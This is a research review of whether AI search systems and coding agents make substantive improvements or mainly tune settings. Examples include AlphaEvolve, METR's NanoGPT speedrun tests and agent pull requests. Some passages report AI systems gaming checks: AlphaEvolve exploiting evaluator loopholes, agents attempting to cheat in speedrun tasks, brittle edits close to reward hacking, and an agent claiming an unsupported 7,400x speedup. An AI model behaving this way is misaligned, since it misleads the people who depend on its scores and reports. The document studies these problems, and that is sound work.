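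Sometimes the idea of calling a library comes from the researchers rather than the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests using SciPy and names SLSQP. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that gave almost no advice. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with the standard prompt, but in only one of the other three. In one version of the problem in *ExpEvolve* (2026), the starting code already calls a solver that finds the best radii for any given centres, so the evolved program only has to choose the 26 centres.

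### The tuning ceiling

To separate structure from constants, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure *s* with a set of constants *θ*. If *f* is the score, the tuning ceiling is the best score that the structure can reach when only its constants change:

C(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ))

The tuning gap is the run's final best score, *F*, minus this ceiling:

G(s) = F − C(s)

A positive gap means the finished search reached a score that *s* can't reach with any choice of constants. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning an earlier program would have done at least as well as continuing the search.

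The researchers estimated the ceiling for 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program and suggested a range for each. An automatic search, which needed no further calls to a language model, then ran each program with 24 sets of values. It chose eight sets at random and 16 by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which values are worth trying next.

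This raised the scores of 22 programs, left eight unchanged and lowered six. A program's true ceiling can't be below its original score, because the original constants are among the options, so 24 attempts weren't enough to find the ceiling for those six. The true ceilings are at least as high as the estimates, so the true gaps are no larger than the measured ones.

For 15 of the programs, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned score with the best score from the full run. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest difference was on a Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The full run of 100 rounds had reached 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. This run had evidently gone badly. A score of 1 probably stands for the best-known answer, in which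 case even 0.886 is well short of what other searches have achieved.

One objection is that the search had to find the structure before anyone could tune it. A program from round 50 is already the product of 50 rounds of evolution, so the experiment shows only that tuning could replace the later rounds. To show that the earlier rounds were also unnecessary, the researchers would have to tune the starting program. It would also be fairer to give the final program the same 24 tuning attempts. If its best score after tuning were higher than the intermediate program's, the later rounds had improved the structure, even though their best score before tuning didn't show it.

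The sample is also small. If the 15 cases were independent, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. Still, 24 evaluations take little compute compared with dozens of further rounds with a language model, so it makes sense to try them before continuing a search. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend publishing the tuning ceiling next to the final score.

### Deleted lines that come back

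The model also often restored lines that had appeared in an ancestor of the program and been deleted. In the median run, these made up about 30% of the lines it added. They usually returned after about five rounds. In one Heilbronn run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, deleted it again and restored it once more.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, character for character, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes comments, blank space and lines that differ only in their numbers. Some of the repetition isn't waste, because undoing a harmful edit is sensible and very common lines, such as a closing bracket, can match by coincidence. Coincidences become more likely as the list of deleted lines grows, which may help to explain why the rate rose over time in 118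 of the 121 runs.

How often a model just retunes constants seems to depend on how it submits its edits. On one contest problem, 20% of the lines a DeepSeek model changed were old lines with new numbers when it wrote patches, but only 2% were when it rewrote the whole program. A patch makes it easy to change a number and leave everything else alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share was 44%.

Each run made about 100 edits, but most contributed nothing to the best program, which was typically only four edits away from the starting program on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. The number of rounds in a run is therefore a poor measure of how much development went into the result. The unused edits aren't necessarily a fault, because a search has to try things that fail.

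### Replays and private tests

If a breakthrough depends on a lucky answer from the model, asking again with the same prompt should rarely reproduce it. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs and reused the prompt behind each one to get ten new answers. The new programs nearly always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original. In the median case, they reached 76% of its score.

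The researchers conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible, but reaching 76% of the score isn't the same as reproducing 76% of the gain. If a parent scores 0.90 and its child 0.95, a replay that makes no improvement still reaches 95% of the child's score. In one example, the replays reached 96%, but the researchers note that these replays had reverted to the parent's approach. In another, on circle packing, the replays matched the breakthrough almost exactly. Measuring each replay against the parent would show which case is more typical.

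The contest problems allowed a different check, because ALE-Bench has private tests that the search never uses. Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 results on these tests, each from one framework on one problem. Nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and the other 12 showed no change on the private tests. By these counts, three of the four frameworks overfitted in at least 30% of their results, although Pelleriti and colleagues report two in the main text.

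Six of the nine losses were small. The other three were severe, including a loss of 1,610 rating points for ShinkaEvolve on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Both had improved on the public tests, so only the private tests could distinguish the good result from the bad one.

Mathematical problems usually have no private tests, but their evaluators can still have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited them. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, the search could find one that was positive at those points and negative in between. The remedy for this kind of reward hacking is a stricter evaluator.

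### Simple sampling on mathematical bounds

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether the machinery of evolutionary search is necessary for mathematics. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving every method the same $20 budget, nearly the same models and a prompt with little expert advice. The first simple method is random sampling, which they also used in the scaffold experiment, here with up to 2,000 programs per problem. The second asks the model for 20 programs, then puts three that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, into the prompt for the next 20, and so on.

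The second method beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Even the first method matched or beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these results don't establish that simple sampling is better, but they make it unlikely that ShinkaEvolve's selection rules give it a large advantage at this budget.

AlphaEvolve, with an unknown but probably much larger budget, did considerably better on some problems. One was to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without evolution, by giving the model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse on the sphere problem and on the search for faster matrix multiplication. Building on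 earlier programs therefore seems to help on hard problems with a large budget, even if it makes little difference on easier ones.

On one of the nine problems, every method reached a bound of 0.3521, which is lower, and therefore better, than the earlier record of 0.3523. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The two can't both stop being negative too close to zero, and each function tried gives an upper bound on the constant that sets this limit. In AlphaEvolve's version, the function is a sum of four terms with only three numbers to choose, and all the methods had probably found the best three.

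Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem by hand, allowing eight terms instead of four and rescaling the terms to avoid rounding errors. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the searches had within the old formulation.

In a sense, this large gain came from changing a constant, the number of terms. But the searches couldn't edit that constant, and changing it gave them a larger class of functions to choose from. Whether an edit changes a number or a line of code is therefore only a rough guide to its depth. Changing a cooling rate adjusts how a program looks for an answer, but increasing the number of terms can make better answers possible.

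### A faster way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve has also found a new algorithm. The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. For 56 years nobody found a method that took fewer multiplications, worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

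This is a substantive improvement by any standard. It gives the same result from fewer multiplications, it works for every pair of such matrices, and the advantage grows with their size. For complex matrices as large as Schardl's, 4,096 by 4,096, Strassen's method takes 13.8 billion multiplications if repeated all the way down, and AlphaEvolve's takes 12.2 billion. (In practice the additions and the movement of data matter too, so the saving in time could be smaller or disappear.)

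Someone who reviewed only the edits that led to the algorithm might reasonably have called many of them shallow, but together they produced a search program that found something new. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually reducing an error, and improved it in 15 steps. It replaced one library optimiser with a similar one, added random noise in several places and introduced about a dozen new constants. One of the more purposeful additions was a penalty that pushes the numbers in the solution towards whole and half numbers, so that the evaluator could round them and check that the method was exact.

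In another case, AlphaEvolve found a general rule by working on many sizes of a problem at once. The problem was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite space whose arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many large primes, which favoured constructions that worked for all of them. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. The improvement is small, since the first two terms match the best earlier result, but it holds for infinitely many primes. The researchers used two other AI systems to prove the size formulas and to check a proof in the formal language Lean.

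Some of AlphaEvolve's shallower results have been useful to Google. One is a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the company's chips. It leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so it is a shallow optimisation by the definition used here, but it made the multiplication routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes Google's engineers collected and kept the other half for testing.

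Testing on new sizes can also show whether an evolved program contains a general method. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) evolved a program that packs 11 hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon. Without further evolution, though with more computing time, the same program set new records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. A program from an ordinary evolutionary search, also evolved on 11 hexagons, produced overlapping hexagons when they tried it on larger numbers.

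An expert then replaced the successful program's library solver with SLSQP, softened some penalties, loosened the limits on the variables and allowed more steps. For 23 hexagons, these small changes reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 5.4848 to 5.4000, beating the previous record of about 5.413. The evolved structure was good enough for a record at that size, but only with a different solver and better constants.

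## Training code for machine learning: changed settings or new methods

The matrix rule that shortened Gemini's training changed only how the chips divided up the arithmetic, not the training method. Other agents edit the training script itself. After each edit, the agent trains a small model with the script and measures how well the model predicts text. The agent keeps the edit if the result is better and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

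The usual measure is the loss. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 4%. Some researchers use bits per byte instead, a version of the same measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

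A hyperparameter is a setting that the programmer chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's numbers. The random seed determines the random choices, such as the numbers the model starts with. The same script with a different seed gives a slightly different loss, so an agent that tries hundreds of edits can pick ones that scored well by chance, as the scaffold searches did.

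Tasks may fix the training time and reward the lowest loss, or fix a target loss and reward the shortest time. In both cases, an edit can help by making the model learn more from each token or by processing tokens faster. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an agent that traced a script's slowness to the software running its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Removing such a bottleneck lets the script train on more text in the same time, though the model learns no more from each token.

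### Settings, borrowed techniques and new methods

The edits in agents' logs fall into three groups, the simplest of which is a changed setting. In one run from *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), a language model altered a proposed set of hyperparameters. It raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3, rounded the batch size from 133,143 to 131,072 (2¹⁷, which suits the hardware) and switched every layer to short-range attention. The new settings gave the best loss of the run up to that point, but the training method was the same.

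An agent can also bring in a known technique. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Opus 4.7 speed up an old version of a public training script. The model wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" in its log, then added value embeddings, which are extra learned vectors that feed into some of the attention layers. Human contributors had added them to the same script two speed records after that version. A borrowed technique can still be a substantive improvement, just as calling a library's sorting function can.

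New methods are much harder to find in the logs. The best candidate is in *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Agents trying to shrink a model made it apply the same block of layers repeatedly instead of storing a separate block for each pass. They then gave each pass its own learned strength, so the shared block could behave differently each time. Chen and colleagues note that this closely parallels other work published in 2026. The agents may have arrived at the idea independently, but looped models of this sort were already known.

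### Tuning fourteen settings or editing the whole script

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether language models are better at this task than ordinary tuning algorithms. They used autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script. A parser collected the script's 14 named settings, including depth, batch size and learning rates, and the team chose a range for each.

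The experiment then compared nine methods, each with 24 hours of training time and three random seeds. Every trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes on one graphics processor. The time a language model spent writing its next proposal did not count towards the 24 hours, which favoured the language models.

One of the tuning algorithms, TPE, splits past trials into better and worse groups and tries values that are more typical of the better group. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution towards the settings that worked. Centaur, the researchers' own method, uses CMA-ES but lets a language model override CMA-ES's proposal in 30% of trials.

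| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte, mean of 3 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | | 0.991 | |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
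| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Letting the Qwen agent edit the whole script, instead of only 14 settings, raised its gain from about 0.0006 to 0.0096. The scores alone don't show how much of that gain came from rewritten code, because an agent with the whole script can also change settings. Random search on the same 14 settings gained 0.0037, several times as much as the settings-only agent. That agent searched very little of the available range. Its proposals stayed close together, and on average each one moved only about a seventh as far from the last as TPE's did.

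A comparison with good tuning is more informative. The starting script's tuning ceiling is the best score its settings can achieve without new code. TPE's score estimates this ceiling, and Centaur's score of 0.9739 shows that the true ceiling is at least that good. No agent that edited the whole script beat 0.9739 on average. Ferreira and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is effectively a tie with three runs each. In this experiment, editing the code produced no measurable gain beyond what tuning could achieve.

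The set-up may have discouraged deeper edits. The agents were told in their prompt that a small gain from deleting code was better than a large gain from adding complexity. They couldn't search for papers or run code analysis tools, and a five-minute trial is too short to show the benefit of a method that helps only later in training.

In Centaur's run with the altered learning rate, the language model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of the tuner, CMA-ES. They may still have contributed to Centaur's success by leading the tuner to settings it would otherwise have missed.

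*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) found a similar result for tables of data. With the same number of trials, ordinary tuning matched or beat the autoresearch loop on three of four datasets. The loop's scores on the final test data also didn't consistently follow its scores during the search. The paper's own method beat ordinary tuning on all four datasets. In this method, the agent wrote interchangeable components and a tuning algorithm chose among them. Many of the components were known techniques, such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training examples. Language models seem to be more useful here for supplying techniques than for choosing numerical settings.

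### Nine targets instead of one

Chen and colleagues got a very different result in October 2026. They kept Karpathy's basic set-up but gave the agents nine separate targets, such as the shortest training time, the smallest model or the least memory per request. A script qualified only if its model reached 1.05 bits per byte and its use of other resources stayed within set limits. Each search could run 100 experiments.

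The starting script trained for 600 seconds. TPE, which could only adjust a fixed list of settings, reduced the time to 510 seconds. Claude Opus 5 reduced it to 210 seconds with a simple scaffold that tries one change at a time. The starting model had 50.3 million parameters. The smallest qualifying model TPE found had 26.4 million, and the best Opus 5 search found one with 13.2 million.

Opus 5 is a newer model than Ferreira and colleagues had, but the change of target probably matters too. Structural changes that no existing setting controls, such as reusing a block of layers, can make a script much faster or smaller. The quality requirement was also slightly looser than the starting script's result, so the agents could trade a little accuracy for speed. All the experiments used the same random seed, but luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 210 and 510 seconds.

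Some of the gains may not carry over to larger models. The memory needed for each active request fell from 33,790 kibibytes to 1 kibibyte, which is too little to store much information about earlier text. The model may have met the quality requirement only because a small model trained for ten minutes makes little use of distant text.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' ideas in a longer run. They used a new search to combine and adapt the ideas to improve quality, then trained the resulting model from scratch for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for the reference program at essentially the same model size. It also had a lower training loss for the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that the edits help beyond ten-minute trials, although better settings may account for some of the 2% gain.

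### Who found what in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer history of people doing the same kind of work. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

METR (2026) classified all 77 with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent. It rated how deep each idea was and separately recorded whether the contributor had imported, adapted or invented it. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31x. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of a training script that computes each update to the model. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later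 adopted it.

Four records credit an AI agent together with a person. All four used imported or adapted ideas, and METR rated them as shallow to moderate. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people, as METR says. About a third of the later records were inventions. If agents invented at that rate, four records would include no inventions about 20% of the time. The list also leaves out failed attempts, and METR doesn't know how much the human partners directed the work.

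### What one per cent costs

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to compare the cost of improvements by people and by agents. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours in total. The combined improvement was 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code and the discussion around it to estimate the hours behind every record. This gave about 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low by a factor of 1.58, so the corrected figure is about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

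The price of 1% is very uncertain. It covers only labour, which is reasonable because the contributors' computing costs were small, but it leaves out the time other researchers spent developing the techniques the contributors imported. By the model's estimates, an invented change took about eight times as many hours per 1% as an imported one.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing over five days. If *a*(*x*) is the percentage improvement an agent has made after spending *x* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point where

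a(x) = x / 2500

so that people would have achieved the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget the agent is the cheaper choice, and above it people are. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, $3,300, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The agents' final improvements, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, are easier to interpret.

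Run-to-run noise matters a great deal when improvements are this small. The agents could score a script as often as they liked, and METR told them to confirm promising edits with eight runs. After the search, METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. An average of 40 runs has less than half the random error of an average of eight, and the new runs were not used to select the scripts, so their average isn't inflated by picking lucky results. In these reruns, all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

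METR also had to prevent cheating, because agents had tried it in earlier versions of the task. The final version kept the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the timer started.

### Mostly settings, and one faster data loader

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the ten main edits by the two strongest models. The table shows seven of them, with METR's estimate of the gain from each.

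| Model | Edit | Gain (%) | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with more of it spent on long texts | 0.6–0.8 | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention range in the last stage | about 0.6 | Mergeable, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55 | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5 | Good |
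| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the model when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5 | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4 | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing some small parameters for the last 40 steps or so | 0.1–0.2 | Mergeable, but less general |

Most of these are changed settings, and none is a new training method like Muon. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely permutations of a few numbers. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help little with other models.

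The two brittle edits come close to reward hacking. The loss fluctuates from one check to the next, so a script that stops as soon as the loss reaches 3.28 owes some of its gain to luck. Freezing part of the model just before the end saves work in this contest because training stops at a set loss, but someone who wants the best model they can get has no such stopping point. Without the rejected edits, roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's would remain.

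The maintainer's favourite change was to the data loader. After reading the step times in its training logs, GPT-5.5 rewrote the loader to copy documents straight into prepared memory instead of joining them first. The new loader produces the same training data with less copying, so it is a substantive improvement to the program, even though the model being trained learns in exactly the same way.

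People also spend much of their time tuning settings. One of the six records from the interviews was a one-line change based on an existing paper, and nearly all the work went into tuning. The change improved the time by 1.3%, almost as much as Opus 4.8 did in its whole run.

The starting point affects what such a test can show. Agents that METR started from record 12 reproduced techniques that people had added later, including the value embeddings, and METR didn't use those runs as evidence. It found no sign that the models knew of any records after number 78, so the agents probably didn't copy their improvements from those later records.

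### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Small contests don't show how much AI contributes to training the largest models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models on a held-out part of its own code after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

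*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Neither publication shows that AI found the methods responsible. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. It says AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models, but not what they were or how much they lowered the loss.

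The timing fits an explanation in which AI contributed little. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, we would expect a long delay followed by sudden improvement, but this pattern doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

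A lower loss can also come from more computing or better data, without any change in method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs, but they show why a falling loss is weak evidence of a new algorithm.

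The evidence that AI speeds up research in general is stronger. METR studied Anthropic's use of its own models and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But models can speed up research by writing code and running more experiments on people's ideas, so this doesn't show that they invented the methods. To find out, a lab would have to remove the changes AI proposed and train again with the same data and computing power.

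## Performance pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects

Coding agents also send performance edits to open-source projects as pull requests, which the maintainers can merge or reject. The reviewer sees a diff, which marks the lines to add and delete, and a description of what the change should achieve. The pull request may also include timings, test results and comments from other people.

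In an example from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent Devin rewrote a slow function that finds free appointment times in Cal.com, an open-source scheduling program. According to Devin's description, the running time fell from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin also added a test that fails if the function takes more than two seconds on a large set of dates. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened the pull request. Nobody reported repeating the timing. Even with a one-second limit, the test would pass if the function became 14 times slower.

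Evidence for a speedup usually comes from a benchmark, a profile or static reasoning. A benchmark measures performance before and after the change, and a profile shows where the program spends time or memory. Static reasoning relies on the code alone, for example to show that building a long text in a buffer takes O(*n*) steps, while repeatedly joining strings takes O(*n*²). It can show that a change reduces the number of steps, but not that the steps it saves took up much of the running time. A benchmark can show that a program is faster without showing why.

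### Agents and people over the same weeks

In their October 2026 study, Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance pull requests by coding agents with 1,130 by people. They started from 1.6 million pull requests, opened between December 2024 and June 2026 in 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and used title rules and a language model to pick out the ones about performance. They then dropped human requests with visible signs of AI help, and any requests that changed only configuration files or had no usable code. They kept all the remaining agent requests and drew an equal number of human ones at random from each week.

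Three language models labelled each pull request, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. To label the kind of optimisation, each model had to choose one of 59 patterns in nine categories, and for 177 requests no two models chose the same one. Nobody checked the final labels by hand.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
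| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, mainly static reasoning | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those, mainly a profile | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Of those, stated any performance number | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The last row shows that only about 42% of all performance requests, in either group, reported validation that included a number. The true share could be somewhat different because the researchers used an automatic text search. It missed numbers in screenshots, and about one in eight of the requests it picked out contained no real performance result.

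Agents' use of benchmarks rose quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, a benchmark was the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated pull requests and 49.4% of the people's. A year later the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%. Agents may now measure more often, or they may have learned to write descriptions that look like human benchmark reports. Peng and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they read the requests without running the code.

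### Algorithm changes, caches and tidying

Agents and people made much the same kinds of change. Changes to memory use, including caching, made up 33.2% of the agents' pull requests and 33.3% of the people's. Algorithm changes made up 21.2% of the agents' and 20.8% of the people's. The largest difference was in changes to input, output and synchronisation, which made up 8.8% of the agents' and 12.0% of the people's. Tidying, such as removing dead code and duplicated work, made up about 13% of the agents' and 15% of the people's, judging by the counts behind the validation figures.

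These categories don't separate shallow changes from deep ones. Tidying code can remove real computation, and the memory category includes both useful caches and ones that help only on a benchmark. The shares also depend heavily on how the categories are defined. Qi and colleagues sorted 1,262 performance fixes by agents into 15 kinds of remedy and found that the main remedy was caching in 20% and a change of algorithm in only 6%. They didn't sort human fixes in the same way, so there is no comparable figure for how often people use caches.

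*What Do AI Agents Actually Change?* (Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues, 2026) divides 216 agent pull requests into 1,254 separate passages of changed code. The most common type of edit, in 37% of passages, was a changed name. Devin made most of these edits, often by replacing a library with a faster one, such as chalk with picocolors, which both colour text in a terminal. Such a swap can be useful, but it doesn't change the program's own algorithm. The 37% figure overstates the share of requests that did this, because a single swap changes a line in every file that uses the library.

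The similarity between the groups is evidence that shallow edits are not peculiar to language models. In SWE-fficiency, models favoured caches and fast paths more than experts did, but the researchers had selected the experts' patches for their clear speedups. Peng and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with ordinary human ones, some of which may not have made anything faster. The groups may still differ within the nine broad categories used to compare them. Models may also have written some of the "human" requests without leaving a visible trace, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

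### Evidence for changes that may not need it

People reported validation for 73.5% of their tidying and 82.8% of their other performance changes, which target a resource such as time or memory. Agents reported it about equally often for both, at 83.0% and 81.7%. When only validation that includes a number is counted, the gap between the two kinds of change widens more for people than for agents. People gave such validation for 25.2% of tidying and 45.8% of other changes, and agents for 37.8% and 42.3%.

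Someone who deletes a duplicated calculation may reasonably think the benefit is obvious, but agents seem to supply evidence whatever the change, perhaps because their instructions or training lead them to include a validation section in every description. Qi and colleagues found that a description's length and layout depend mostly on which agent wrote it, with a median length of 39 words for OpenAI's Codex and 393 for GitHub Copilot. Extra evidence does no harm, but reviewers can't take it as a sign that the agent considered whether the particular change needed testing.

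Neither group often reported the drawbacks of a change. Of the 96 requests that added a cache or buffer and reported a measured gain in speed, throughput or data traffic, only 17 also reported higher memory use. Some of the others may have used little extra memory, but a reviewer would have had to measure it to find out.

### Why the pilot found a wider gap

An earlier pilot by the same group, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), had suggested that agents were much less likely than people to support their claims. Among 407 pull requests from 2025 and earlier, 45.7% of those by agents and 63.6% of those by people included validation. In one request, the agent's description claimed a 7,400x speedup without benchmark code to support it.

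Part of the change since the pilot is real. In the larger study, agents reported validation less often than people in the first half of the period (69.5% against 74.1%) but more often in the second (88.0% against 83.5%). However, the first half covers roughly the same months as the pilot, and its gap is under 5 points, compared with 18 in the pilot. Most of the narrowing must therefore come from how the researchers chose or labelled the requests.

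The pilot took agents' pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars but people's from repositories with at least 500, which may have had stricter standards. After exclusions, only 77 human requests remained in the comparison, so the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6 to 30 points. In the pilot, two models labelled each request and people settled disagreements, while the larger study used three newer models and a majority vote. This difference in labelling may help to explain why the agents' rate for roughly the same months is 24 points higher in the larger study.

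### What a rejection means

*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2025) found that projects rejected 36.5% of agents' performance pull requests, compared with 22.7% of the agents' other pull requests. The study used BERTopic, a program that clusters similar texts, to sort the 1,221 performance pull requests into 52 topics, and then grouped these into ten categories. Projects most often rejected changes to user interfaces, AI features and analytics. Low-level changes, such as work on compilers, had much higher acceptance rates and the shortest merge times. *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub* (2026) also found that performance changes and bug fixes were the least successful among 33,000 agent pull requests.

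The differences between categories may have more to do with who could merge the request. Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level requests. Codex users open its requests from their own accounts and usually merge them themselves, while Devin opens requests from its own account and someone else has to merge them. Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 73% of Codex's performance fixes but only 30% of Devin's. Acceptance hardly varied with the kind of fix, except that projects were less likely to merge fixes that postponed work until it was needed.

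The same study also found that 61% of rejected performance fixes had no stated reason, and that someone asked for a measurement in only 3%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) inspected 353 rejected agent requests of all kinds and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason.

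Part of the gap in merge rates between agents and people has a similar explanation. Qi and colleagues compared all kinds of pull requests in five repositories that receive many from both groups. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's, but people often merged their own requests without anyone else's approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. Agents got approval from another person less often, but projects merged 95% of their approved requests, compared with 96% of people's.

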